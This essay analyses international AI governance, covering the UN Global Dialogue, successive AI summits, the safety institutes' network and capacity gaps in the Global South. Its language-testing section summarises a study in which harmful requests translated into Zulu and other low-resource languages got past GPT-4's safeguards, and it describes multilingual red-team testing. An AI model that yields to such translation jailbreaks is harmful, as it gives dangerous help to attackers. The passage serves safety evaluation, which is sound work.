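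The hosts planned no negotiated outcome, as Global Issues reported beforehand, although they hoped for pledges. The main result was a proposal. Guterres asked UN members to begin talks on a multilateral AI risk management framework, which would include:

- safety measures that all countries have in common
- similar methods for testing models
- clear standards and safeguards
- a minimum level of transparency
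- evaluation and oversight of advanced models by independent bodies
- help for countries that could not otherwise apply the rest

Guterres wants governments to develop the framework within a year and to share information about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A Caribbean central bank choosing an AI agent to process payments, for example, may now have little information beyond what the seller provides. Under the framework, the bank could compare independent evaluations that use the same terms and find out whether the agent had nearly caused an accident at another bank.

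The framework would be voluntary, and countries could use it to build their own safety institutions. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," Gill said. The proposal will also lose its main sponsor when Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

The summit also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Xinhua reports that participants proposed giving every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI. A regional pool makes sense for small states because one island could hardly keep a large cluster busy or pay for it alone. But the neighbours would have to decide where to put the chips, who pays for the electricity and who uses the chips first. Neither of Xinhua's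 two reports on the Call mentions a sum of money, a deadline or a list of signatories.

Mottley made the most concrete demand of the day in a public conversation with Guterres. She agreed that a frontier AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. She argued that the ability to say "No more" has to be a condition of the sale.

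A government could get part of this by contract. When it buys access to a model running in a foreign data centre, it could insist on a way to end that access at once, for itself and perhaps for everyone in the country. This would help little in the case of the hacked bank, though, because the agent might be working for a customer abroad. And the seller can't switch off an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, because it runs on their own machines.

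The other difficulty is bargaining power. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a company might give up the sale rather than agree. The demand would be much harder to refuse if many buyers made it together. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, similarly argued in a video message to the summit that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call, a separate appeal on AI security, to enter markets.

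### Weak powers, a reluctant superpower and many speeches

The most obvious objection is that neither the Dialogue nor the proposed framework can compel anyone to act. Guterres largely concedes this. He told Mottley that power is moving from states to a small number of companies and people, and that the institutions founded after World War II, including the UN, are "today not adequately equipped" for the change.

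Defenders can reply that a voluntary text still helps governments that want to regulate but lack the staff to work out how. A ministry could copy the framework's tests into a national law or a purchasing contract, which would bind companies. This reply is reasonable, but it limits the UN to providing good drafts and leaves enforcement to each government. Mottley herself argued that power will stay concentrated unless governments are willing to pass laws against it.

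American resistance is more serious. The Assembly created the Dialogue by consensus, but the United States opposed the draft resolution on AI governance that one of the Assembly's committees approved in November 2026. Other countries could adopt common tests and vocabulary without the United States, but they could not easily get independent evaluators inside American companies before a model's release, which is the part of the framework that matters most for frontier safety. A senior American diplomat is due to attend the Bridgetown meeting, which suggests that the United States hasn't abandoned the subject, though attending a meeting with no negotiated outcome requires little commitment.

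Another worry is that countries will speak and nothing will follow. If each of the 163 delegations in Geneva had spoken for three minutes, the speeches alone would have lasted more than eight hours. An article in EJIL: Talk! objects that "Dialogues are not concurrent monologues" and reports difficulty finding a shared understanding of the problem in the statements. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China, the main negotiating group of developing countries at the UN, did not mention human rights. The speakers also said little about which forum should keep AI development from threatening peace and security.

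The scholars identified access to AI technology and the ability to govern it as one recurring theme that suits the UN and could produce commitments. This is good for development but less encouraging for anyone who hoped a universal forum would concentrate on the safety of frontier models, because what most countries agree on is expanding their access to AI.

Civil society groups from the Global South have a different complaint. Three days before the Geneva meeting, two coalitions published Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026). They argue that the emerging AI order lacks legitimacy because a handful of American and Chinese corporations control over 90 percent of the world's AI data centre capacity, while communities in the South supply labour, minerals, land, energy and water without a share of the power.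 The many summits on AI governance, they add, have failed to deal with this. They asked the Dialogue to commit to five things:

- an end to "AI extractivism", meaning this one-sided use of the South's labour and resources
- common but differentiated responsibilities, a principle from climate law under which all states have duties but richer ones carry more of the burden
- action against corporate impunity in the data and AI supply chains
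- rules on data that produce fairness between countries
- investment in public computing power for the whole world

The four areas of convergence in the co-chairs' summary include the call for investment in computing power, at least in general terms, but do not mention extraction, corporate impunity or heavier duties for rich states. The coalitions' statement is therefore evidence both for and against working through the UN. The coalitions chose to make their demands there, presumably because they could not expect a better hearing elsewhere, but the summary left out most of what they wanted.

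Other participants had more doubts about the process than about the politics. Chima (2026), speaking for a network of civil society groups in *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*, told delegates of feeling "a bit uneasy". Chima said that governments were still trying to get internet governance right when they came under pressure to leap ahead to AI, and that they should build on the UN's existing digital forums. South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls for financing and measurable progress on commitments governments have already made. López conceded in her opening speech that taking part requires much more than being in the room.

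The best reply to the critics is that it is too early to judge the forum after one two-day meeting. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the UN's strength is that it combines universal membership with political legitimacy, but acknowledges that universality also makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator. New York will be a fairer test than Geneva because governments have to agree on something there. If the 2027 common understandings only repeat the four areas from 2026, the critics will have been right about the speeches.

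### What this means for a regional forum

In principle, the UN and a regional forum work well together. When Guterres launched the Dialogue, he said it would complement the work of regional organisations. A forum could settle a region's wording before May 2027 and choose who will defend it in New York, which would save its delegates hours of speaking time. Caribbean governments, for example, could first agree on a specific demand such as Mottley's shut-off clause and then take it to the UN.

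A small state that relies on a common position gains the backing of other states but may lose the point it cares about most. Uruguay, a member of the Group of 77, used its own statement in Geneva to support human rights language that the group had left out of its statement. A regional group is smaller and might be less prone to this, but Kenya and Nigeria would have the same problem.

Regional forums and the UN compete for people and money. An official who spends the spring preparing for UN meetings in New York can't also write an African report on AI safety. The fund for AI capacity that Guterres has proposed, the regional pools of chips and a forum's secretariat would all have to seek money from much the same governments, companies and foundations. According to the African Observatory, initiatives on the continent already tend to start from nothing, grow, run out of money and collapse,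 and then somebody starts another.

The Observatory's own conclusion counts against creating a new forum. In its submission, which appears under the Global Center on AI Governance, where Segun and Adams work, the Observatory supports regional positions and identifies an opening for a permanent African institution, possibly a purpose-built one. Overall, though, it prefers to fund and connect the platforms Africa already has "rather than creating new regional instruments". On that view, the AU would do better to assign an existing body to prepare for New York than to spend the months before May founding a forum.

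## The case for small groups of capable states

The UN's first dialogue on AI brought 163 delegations to Geneva and ended with a summary that few governments would object to. Anyone who wants strict rules for frontier AI soon therefore has a reason to start with a smaller group. On this view, the states that can test, build or restrict the most capable models should agree among themselves first, and other states should join later.

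Governments seem to act on this view more often than they defend it in print. Adan's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* sets out the reasons for it fairly, but argues the other way overall. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published the post shortly before the 2023 Bletchley summit. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, was closer to a firm supporter. In a UK government press release from the Seoul summit, Donelan said that after Britain announced the first AI safety institute, "other nations followed this call to arms by establishing their ...".

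### Reasons to start small

A small group of similar countries can agree quickly. At the two-day Bletchley meeting, 28 countries and the European Union issued a joint text on frontier AI. The UN promised a dialogue on AI governance in 2024 but will not negotiate a text there until May 2027.

But small groups that agree quickly don't always follow through. In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU decided to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, the point at which a model's abilities become too dangerous without extra safeguards. They wanted proposals ready for the next summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. That summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no shared thresholds. In November 2026, an even smaller group of governments promised to establish a common framework for managing much the same risks.

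The argument from leverage has better evidence. Most of the risk comes from the few countries that host leading AI companies, so if those countries adopt responsible policies, everyone faces much less danger. In Seoul, sixteen companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe signed safety commitments, and the leading developers agreed to publish how they would measure the risks of their models. Donelan said that companies would set risk thresholds above which they would not release a model. A lower-resource state could hardly have obtained that promise on its own.

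It is less clear which states count as capable. The United States and China host nearly all the companies at the frontier. The Netherlands can restrict AI without building it, because a Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, while Norway can do neither. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) quotes Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, as saying at the New Delhi summit that "the global north of artificial intelligence is two countries and a few companies". If membership depended on leverage, most of the G7 would not qualify, so a group of rich states can't use this argument to exclude Kenya.

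Some of the work needs specialists and secrecy. Publishing a detailed test of whether a model can help somebody make a nerve agent would be dangerous. A company could also train its model on leaked questions, and the scores would then mean very little. Canada's safety institute favours openness about methods but would withhold details such as the datasets for chemical, biological and cyber tests, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

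This justifies limiting who sees the questions, but it is a weak argument for limiting who writes the rule. All 193 UN members could agree, without their diplomats ever seeing the nerve-agent test, that no company should release a model that fails it.

Supporters of small groups also expect good rules to spread. Adan cites as precedents the European Union's data protection law, which governments elsewhere have imitated, and a plan for a global minimum tax on companies, which began in the OECD and the G20 and grew to include more than 130 countries. The tax plan is a mixed precedent, however, because Kenya and Nigeria refused to join the 2021 agreement, and African states then led a successful campaign for the United Nations to negotiate its own tax convention. A government that arrives late can sign, stay out or seek a new agreement elsewhere, but it can seldom renegotiate the existing text.

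### Reasons to invite others early

Adan's main argument against waiting concerns compliance. Like the UN's Advisory Body, Adan expects AI to become cheaper and spread to many more countries. For some dangers, one careless country is enough to put people everywhere at risk. Adan's example is software for designing biological molecules, which needs comparatively little computing power. A single government could create this risk by failing to stop somebody from publishing a tool useful for making biological weapons.

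A supporter of small groups could accept all of this and reply that other countries must join eventually, but not at the start. That reply depends on how soon they are needed, which may be immediately for an open-weight model, because a user in any country can strip out the safeguards on the day of release.

Adan also argues that governments are more likely to keep to rules they helped to write. Major economies negotiated the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement largely among themselves, and Adan thinks both faltered because the countries left out came to distrust them. These examples are weaker than the argument because participants, not the excluded countries, defeated both agreements. The investment talks collapsed in 1998 after France pulled out, and the European Parliament rejected the anti-counterfeiting agreement in 2012. If anything, the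 two cases suggest that a closed negotiation can look illegitimate even to the citizens of the countries taking part.

The prediction about rival groups has held up better. Adan warned in 2023 that China would fill the gap if Western countries left developing ones out, and pointed to an AI study group that China had announced within BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China and its partners founded in July 2026, fits that warning. But it was founded five months after the New Delhi summit, by which time dozens of developing countries had joined the Western-led series. Including them late did not prevent a rival organisation, and it is impossible to know whether including them earlier would have.

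Experts from the countries left out also know things that testers need. At a meeting in New Delhi, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation explained that a pregnant woman in Malawi whose waters have broken reports it in words that literally mean "I have thrown away water". A chatbot giving health advice would miss the emergency if it relied on the literal English. A tester in London would be unlikely to think of this. This is a reason to hire Malawian testers, but it does not show that Malawi's government needs a seat in the negotiations.

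The argument from legitimacy supports a seat for Global South countries, whatever the practical results. Adan holds, much as Guterres does, that people affected by AI should have a say in the rules. A supporter of small groups might answer that those people would also suffer if slow negotiations let a catastrophe happen. That answer holds only if adding members slows or weakens safety rules.

### Do more members weaken the text?

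The four AI summits provide a rough test of the case for small groups, because the number of signatories grew while the language on severe risk faded. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) is the source for Bletchley, and *More Countries Join New Delhi Declaration On AI Impact* (Construction World, 2026) is the main source for New Delhi.

| Summit | Signatories | Wording on severe risk | Main commitments |
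|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 states and the EU | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Support a research network on frontier safety and meet again in 2024 |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' text) | 27 states and the EU | "severe risks", with chemical weapons, biological weapons and evasion of human oversight as examples | Develop proposals for shared risk thresholds before the next summit |
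| Paris, February 2025 | More than 60 | None comparable | Work on AI in the public interest and on AI's use of energy |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 on 21 February, later 91, including organisations | Emphasis on social and economic effects | Cooperate on mitigation and capacity building |

At New Delhi, frontier companies promised, alongside the declaration, to share data on how people use their models and to develop benchmarks of how well the models perform in different languages. These commitments are useful, particularly for countries whose languages the companies have neglected, but they do not set thresholds for when a model is too dangerous to release.

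The share of signatories from the Global South hardly changed between the first two summits. Nine of the 28 states at Bletchley were from the Global South: Brazil, Chile, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. Eight of the 27 in Seoul were, since Mexico had joined while Brazil and China were missing from the list. (Adding Singapore, Türkiye and the two Gulf states would raise the figures to 13 and 12.)

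Much of the growth in Paris came from Europe. The New Delhi total of 91 includes organisations as well as states, so each region's exact share can't be calculated from it. But only 52 UN members belong to the two regional groups that cover Europe and the other Western states, so at least 39 signatories were other states or organisations, and few of those are likely to be organisations.

Supporters of small groups can point to a correlation between larger groups and weaker safety language, but the details fit their explanation badly. Nigeria, Rwanda and Indonesia all accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley and the still more specific wording in Seoul.

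The Seoul summit also produced agreements among groups of different sizes. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' texts, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI*. The leaders' main declaration, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), calls for cooperation on "safety, innovation and inclusivity" and for bridging digital divides. The ministers' text, backed by 27 states, contained the agreement to develop thresholds for severe risk. The sharper language about danger therefore came from the larger group, when the smaller one was already widening the agenda.

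The host's aims shape a summit's theme more than the number of guests does. Britain called its meeting the AI Safety Summit, France called its the AI Action Summit, and India called its the AI Impact Summit. A host settles the theme and starts drafting before most guests have replied. India wanted to put development at the centre, and would probably have done so even if it had invited only thirty guests.

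American policy also changed. The Biden administration had backed the early summits, but Donald Trump was president by the time of the Paris meeting, where Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation. The United States refused to sign the Paris statement. Britain also refused, saying the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The two countries are among the most capable states in AI, and they objected for nearly opposite reasons.

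For a group meant to control frontier AI, losing China is a much bigger problem than admitting Rwanda. At Bletchley, the American commerce secretary and a Chinese vice minister sat side by side on stage, although some delegates disliked China's presence, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Global Adversaries and Allies Reach First Agreement on Containing AI Risks*. China took part in Seoul but did not sign the ministers' text.

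Four summits are too few to separate these causes, especially since they all changed at about the same time. Wider membership probably does shift the agenda, because most governments mainly want access to AI. But the summits provide little evidence that developing countries weakened the language on severe risk, and some evidence that the most powerful governments lost interest in it.

### The institutes' network and Kenya's seat

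The international network of AI safety institutes is a useful comparison because its membership stayed the same from its launch in San Francisco in November 2024 to mid-2026. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

In December 2025, members of the international network of AI safety institutes dropped the word "safety" from its name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The change reflects the network's evolving priorities, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Those priorities did not result from an influx of new members. The American institute hosted the meeting that confirmed the new name, and two months later it promised to "advocate for U.S. interests"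 in the network (NIST, 2026).

The network's work is technical. Its mission statement, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), describes a forum for building a common understanding of risks and how to reduce them. When institutes test a model together, the hard part is making their results comparable. If one team asks a model dangerous questions in Japanese and another asks them in Kiswahili but allows more attempts at each question, a difference in the scores may come from the extra attempts rather than the language.

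The network's first guide to good practice, which members finished in 2026, deals with this sort of problem. Testers should first define what they want to find out and choose suitable benchmarks, then agree on the model's settings and how to score its answers. They should also decide how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities, since too little effort may leave some undetected. Finally, they should keep proper logs and check them for errors.

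According to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members have also agreed that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently from place to place. African researchers have asked for this, but the agreement is not evidence that Kenya brought it about, because Japan, Singapore and others have the same interest.

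Kenya joined without a full institute because the network also admitted government offices with a mandate for AI safety and evaluation, according to Kenya Daily Monitor's *Kenya Leads Africa's Participation in The International AI Safety Network Launch* (2024). Its representative was Thigo, whom President William Ruto had appointed only that March to a post that no other African country had, according to Opoku's *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*. This was a clever and cheap way to get a seat, and other governments could copy it if the members let them in. But Kenya had one envoy alongside countries with whole teams of testers. When members published essays on open questions in testing in 2026, the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes wrote them.

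One of those essays could help a country in Kenya's position. In it, France's institute recommends that testers who are short of time, money and computing power first identify the decision the test will inform. They should then run light tests and go further only if those reveal something.

Thigo spoke at the launch of a research network for the Global South in February 2026. According to Digital Watch's summary, he said that Kenya is the only Global South member of the institutes' network. In the transcript he says, "we're the only member of the international network of AI safety institutes", which cannot be what he meant. The summary's version is right if the Global South means developing countries. The only other member with a serious claim to be in the Global South is Singapore, which belongs to the Group of 77 at the UN but is richer than most of Europe. It is safer to say that Kenya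 is the only African member, and that no country from Latin America, the Caribbean or the Pacific islands belongs. India and China are not members either.

### Two calls in the autumn of 2026

The appeal that Norway and Finland launched in September and the Paris Call of November both started with small groups of governments, but the two initiatives differ greatly in their requests to companies.

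The Norwegian and Finnish text demands mandatory testing and describes a new international institution that might set standards, help with verification, and convene states when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. Its list of supporters grew quickly, from 20 states and the European Commission on 21 September to 21 states and the Commission a day later (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*) and 32 states by 20 November.

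Besides Kenya and South Africa, the first signers included Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the wealthy states of Bahrain, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted at the time that France was not among the first signers.

Seven weeks later France published its own text, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which companies as well as governments signed. Governments, researchers and developers promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive test results, and share information about serious incidents. Developers also promise to have ways of shutting down their models, even during training, and governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers.

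Published lists of the signatories differ. The Canadian prime minister's office named six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies as signing on 9 November, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but only nine companies, as it omitted the Japanese firm Sakana AI. Sierra Leone was the only lower-resource state on either list. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, but Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments were absent.

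The Paris Call counts against the idea that small groups write stricter rules. Its developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the text sets no deadlines. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, considers it weak, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. The larger September group asked for mandatory testing without qualification.

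This comparison is a little unfair to the Paris Call, whose weaker wording probably reflects the presence of companies more than the number of states. No company signed the September appeal, and prime ministers can easily demand that other countries' companies submit to tests. The Paris Call's promises are hedged, but they may be worth more than the appeal's firm demands because OpenAI signed them.

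Starting with a small group also leaves open how other states will join. The two calls accept new signatures, but new signers endorse a finished text. Participation can be patchy as a result, as Kenya's case shows. According to Capital FM Kenya's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026), the country was preparing in September 2026 to lead an African initiative on AI safety, a subject that Thigo said had gained momentum after talks between Ruto and Emmanuel Macron. Yet Kenya was on neither of the early lists for Macron's Paris Call.

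Some governments are working in even smaller groups. On 12 November Britain and Norway agreed to cooperate on AI security and international governance (UK government, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Britain also wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). That would test the promise that others can join later, because the African Union is a member of the G20 and could ask for changes before the text is final. To do so, it would need people who can identify flaws in a proposed testing standard.

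## The case for building capacity first

Few African governments employ anyone who could find flaws in a testing standard, whoever wrote it. Supporters of building capacity first therefore want to fund laboratories, computing power and staff before meetings. A government that can't test a model has to trust the company selling it and, in negotiations, the other delegations.

This view has some official backing in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), which Guterres submitted to the General Assembly. Guterres sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" (tier 0) to "AI developers" (tier 4). Tier 0 countries have hardly any expertise and unreliable electricity and internet connections. A tier 1 country often has a national AI strategy, some computers in universities or government institutions, and a small pool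 of AI professionals. Guterres lists effective participation in international talks on AI as a feature of tier 1, which implies that tier 0 countries can't yet manage it. However, the tiers are not based on a study of what countries win in negotiations.

Encode Justice (2025), a youth-led campaign group, similarly asked rich countries to help found AI safety institutes in the Global South, starting with a feasibility study within six months. Independent testers would also be useful to rich countries, because companies carry out many of the safety assessments of their own models, according to UN News's (2026) account of the UN Scientific Panel's first report.

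### How large the gaps are

Gill's figures of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones come from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, according to Global Issues. These teams help organisations contain cyberattacks and recover from them. The World Bank classes only about 25 countries as low-income, but even if each of the six teams were in a different country, about three in four of those countries would have none.

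The comparison leaves out middle-income countries, which include Kenya, India, Brazil and most other Global South countries. Barbados, whose prime minister worries about hacked banks, counts as high-income. The figures are also only a rough measure of readiness for AI incidents, because a team that can stop ransomware may not know how to respond when an AI agent misbehaves.

Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but, by the usual estimate, less than 1 percent of its data centre capacity. That estimate dates from 2021 or earlier. Africa's share of supercomputers is also below 1 percent. Counting data centres can overstate a country's computing power. In the Internet Governance Forum's *Bridging the Compute Divide* (2025), Fabro Steibel, director of the Brazilian research institute ITS Rio, said that Brazil has 1 percent of the world's data centres but only 0.2 percent of its computing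 power.

Many governments also lack AI plans and the people to carry them out. According to the United Nations, 59 percent of its members and 84 percent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy in 2024. At a meeting described in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026), Thigo said that most African governments lack the technical talent to carry out an AI policy, and that many of them think "AI is ChatGPT".

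### Testing models in more languages

Many models perform worse in languages with little digital text to train on. In some of these languages, users can also get around a model's safety protections more easily, according to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary of the Scientific Panel's second brief. The problem extends from African languages to Caribbean creoles, allAfrica reports, although safety figures for the creoles seem to be scarce.

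In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach machine-translated 520 harmful English requests into other languages, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the answers back. GPT-4 gave harmful help less than 1 percent of the time in English and 53 percent in Zulu. An attacker who tried Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani would have succeeded in at least one language for 79 percent of the requests. OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 several times since then, so these percentages are a poor guide to current models.

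Singapore led a more recent test in 2025, which involved every member of the international network of AI safety institutes except the United States. The members gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to break through safeguards. People and an AI model both graded the answers.

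The safeguards varied in strength across languages and types of harm. The AI grader also varied in reliability, which matters for the argument about capacity because a laboratory in London that lets an AI model grade answers in Kiswahili may pass a model that a Kenyan grader would fail. Kiswahili was the only language of African origin in the test, which included no Caribbean creole.

The computing for a test like this is cheap. If each prompt and its answer total 1,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models process), 6,000 prompts would use six million tokens and cost $60 at $10 per million. Checking the answers at two minutes each would take one person 200 hours, or five working weeks. Testing whether an AI agent can break into a computer network needs far more computing power, but a government can learn something useful about safety in its own languages without owning a data centre.

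The Scientific Panel advises that countries can use existing systems, adapt open models or build their own, and that data is what they can reuse most and what gets the least investment, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). In *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, Grigorian (2026) adds that many indebted governments have little money for costly AI industrial policies. Both arguments favour hiring people and collecting data before buying chips.

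### What exists and what is still a plan

The main proposals differ greatly in how far they have got.

| Project | Who pays | Who decides | Delivered so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| African AI safety institute | Unclear | Unclear | A smaller research hub, led from South Africa |
| Global South Network for Trustworthy AI | Unclear | Fifteen member organisations | A launch and plans for five projects |
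| Safety benchmarks in 25 or more African languages | Unclear | No single body | Related language tools, but no full set of benchmarks |
| Global Fund for AI | Governments and foundations, if they volunteer | A committee of donors, UN bodies and others, including recipients | A report on options and a target of $3 billion |

Segun and colleagues proposed an AI safety institute for all of Africa in the same 2025 white paper as the AU safety forum. At the time, no African country had a safety institute, and they found meaningful safety activity only in Ghana, Kenya, Morocco, Rwanda and South Africa. One shared institute would cost much less than 55 national ones, but governments would have to agree on where to put it and which languages to test first.

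The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which has Canadian and British funding, provides some of the needed capacity. Much of its current work concerns harms to women and girls, which its researchers are cataloguing with community organisations, according to the Global Center on AI Governance. The catalogue could fill a gap. Chinasa Okolo, an AI policy specialist at the UN, told the roundtable that searching a database of AI incidents for "Africa" leads to results about African Americans, Digital Watch reports. But a government can't use a catalogue of harms to determine whether the next model is safe to buy.

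The University of Cape Town, which helps run the hub, is also setting up an African Compute Initiative to share graphics processing units with researchers at other African universities.

The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI started at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Urvashi Aneja, whose organisation Digital Futures Lab helped found the network, argued that many countries are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon, so independent groups should test how AI systems work in clinics, schools and offices. According to Digital Watch, the network planned five projects for its first year: multilingual benchmarks, a classification of gender-related harms, guidelines for government purchasing, better testing methods and an assessment of AI tools for health workers. The purchasing guidelines may be the most useful to small governments, which could copy them into contracts without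 passing a law.

Work on African languages is further along. The Masakhane African Languages Hub, which grew out of a volunteer effort that began in 2019 with no funding, is building AI tools for 50 of the continent's most spoken languages. Participants in a discussion covered by Digital Watch's *Responsible AI for Shared Prosperity* argued that private companies will invest in English and Mandarin but neglect smaller languages, so governments and foundations have to fund that work. Masakhane's 50 languages are twice the white paper's minimum, although a translation tool is not a safety benchmark. Most of Africa's more than 2,000 languages would still have neither a translation tool nor a safety benchmark.

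### The Global Fund

The fund is by far the largest of the proposals. Guterres suggested in 2025 that $1 billion to $3 billion could move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. Independent technical panels would assess the projects, and the fund would close once it had met its goals. Large technology companies could also voluntarily contribute 0.01 to 0.05 percent of the value of certain transactions, which is at most five cents on a $100 purchase. A similar charge on airline tickets has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, but companies could decline to join a voluntary scheme.

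The UN classes 92 of its members as least developed, landlocked developing or small island developing states. If the fund shared its money equally among them, each would get roughly $11 million to $33 million. Canada gave its AI safety institute C$50 million for five years, close to the upper figure. A poor country could start a respectable testing laboratory with its share only if it spent almost nothing on data, training and computing power for anyone else.

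So far the fund has no money to share and has not attracted any well-publicised pledge. In New Delhi, Guterres described the $3 billion target as less than 1 percent of one technology company's annual revenue, according to UN News (2026). In July, he was still promising to present recommendations soon, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*, and in November the fund was still a proposal. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9* page, which tracks progress, lists the first milestone as "completed", but that milestone was to submit the report on financing options.

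Other money may arrive sooner. *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme began implementing their AI 10 Billion Initiative in October 2026, starting with five countries. But large announcements deserve some caution. A summit on AI in Africa resolved in 2025 to establish a $60 billion fund, and the United Nations warned that several recent AI funding announcements did not clearly identify their funding sources.

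### Turning a test result into influence

A country that finds a failure in an AI model that others have missed can use the finding to bargain for influence. Suppose a laboratory in Kingston found that a model refuses to explain how to sabotage a water pump when asked in English, but explains it when asked in Jamaican Patois. The developer would want the prompts to repair the model. Other governments would want them too, because an attacker anywhere could paste in the same prompts. Jamaica could offer them to the international network of AI safety institutes in return for a place on the team that designs the network's next test.

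An offer to share knowledge of a model's failure is valuable only if others can't easily find the failure themselves. Yong, Menghini and Bach found GPT-4's weakness in Zulu while working at an American university and using translation software, so South Africa gained no bargaining power from it. Local testers have a bigger advantage with failures that translation software misses, such as one involving the Malawian expression for broken waters.

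In 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to the World Health Organization's laboratories, because foreign companies could use them to develop vaccines that Indonesians might be unable to afford. Other countries needed the samples to track the virus. In 2011, the organisation's members adopted a framework under which companies that benefit from shared samples contribute money, vaccines or other help.

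Indonesia changed the rules, but its method could have led to deaths. A government that kept quiet about a dangerous flaw in an AI model would deserve the same criticism. It would also have less bargaining power than Indonesia had, because a virus sample is much harder to replace than a set of prompts.

The closest example in AI comes from India. Abhishek Singh of India's AI mission complained that companies mostly test their models in English, although India has 22 official languages. At the New Delhi summit, the companies promised multilingual benchmarks, which partly addressed his complaint. However, India was the host and is an enormous market, and it isn't clear that any particular test result influenced the companies. A small state winning a concession with its own test would be more convincing evidence, but no such case is well known.

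### Capacity also comes from meetings

People who want representation first reply that governments hand out contacts, data and money at the meetings poor countries would miss. The New Delhi summit supports their argument. Companies made their promises on benchmarks and usage data there, and the Global South network began there too, with offers of help from Microsoft and others. The UN is also organising a network of centres for exchanging AI expertise, and more than 20 countries had nominated a centre by July 2026.

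The Global Fund is an even better example, because it can't exist until governments and other donors agree to pay for it. The South Centre asked for the fund at the Geneva meeting, in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). If poor countries stayed away from such meetings until they had laboratories, they would be less likely to get the money to build them. Guterres's definition of minimum capacity includes international collaboration alongside skills, computing power and data, so even the UN's tiers do not put capacity strictly before participation.

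Kenya belonged to the network of institutes that ran the 2025 language test, and membership may have brought Kenyans both experience and results about their own language, Kiswahili. The evidence for the second benefit is weaker, because the network also tested Telugu and Farsi, and neither India nor Iran is a member.

Leaving the rules until later may also make some people less safe. When donors build up a ministry's technical abilities, the added computing power and trained staff can help the government watch its critics as well as test models. Segun and colleagues report that activists in Uganda objected to the police's use of facial recognition, which the police said had helped them find more than 836 suspects.

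### Evidence that would settle the order

Kenya got its seat in 2024 without a full safety institute and took part in joint testing a year later, which suggests that participation came before capacity. But it was already the only African country with all three kinds of safety activity in the Global Index's 2021–2023 evidence, so capacity may have come first. One country is not enough evidence to show which generally comes first, especially when that country has an unusually active technology envoy.

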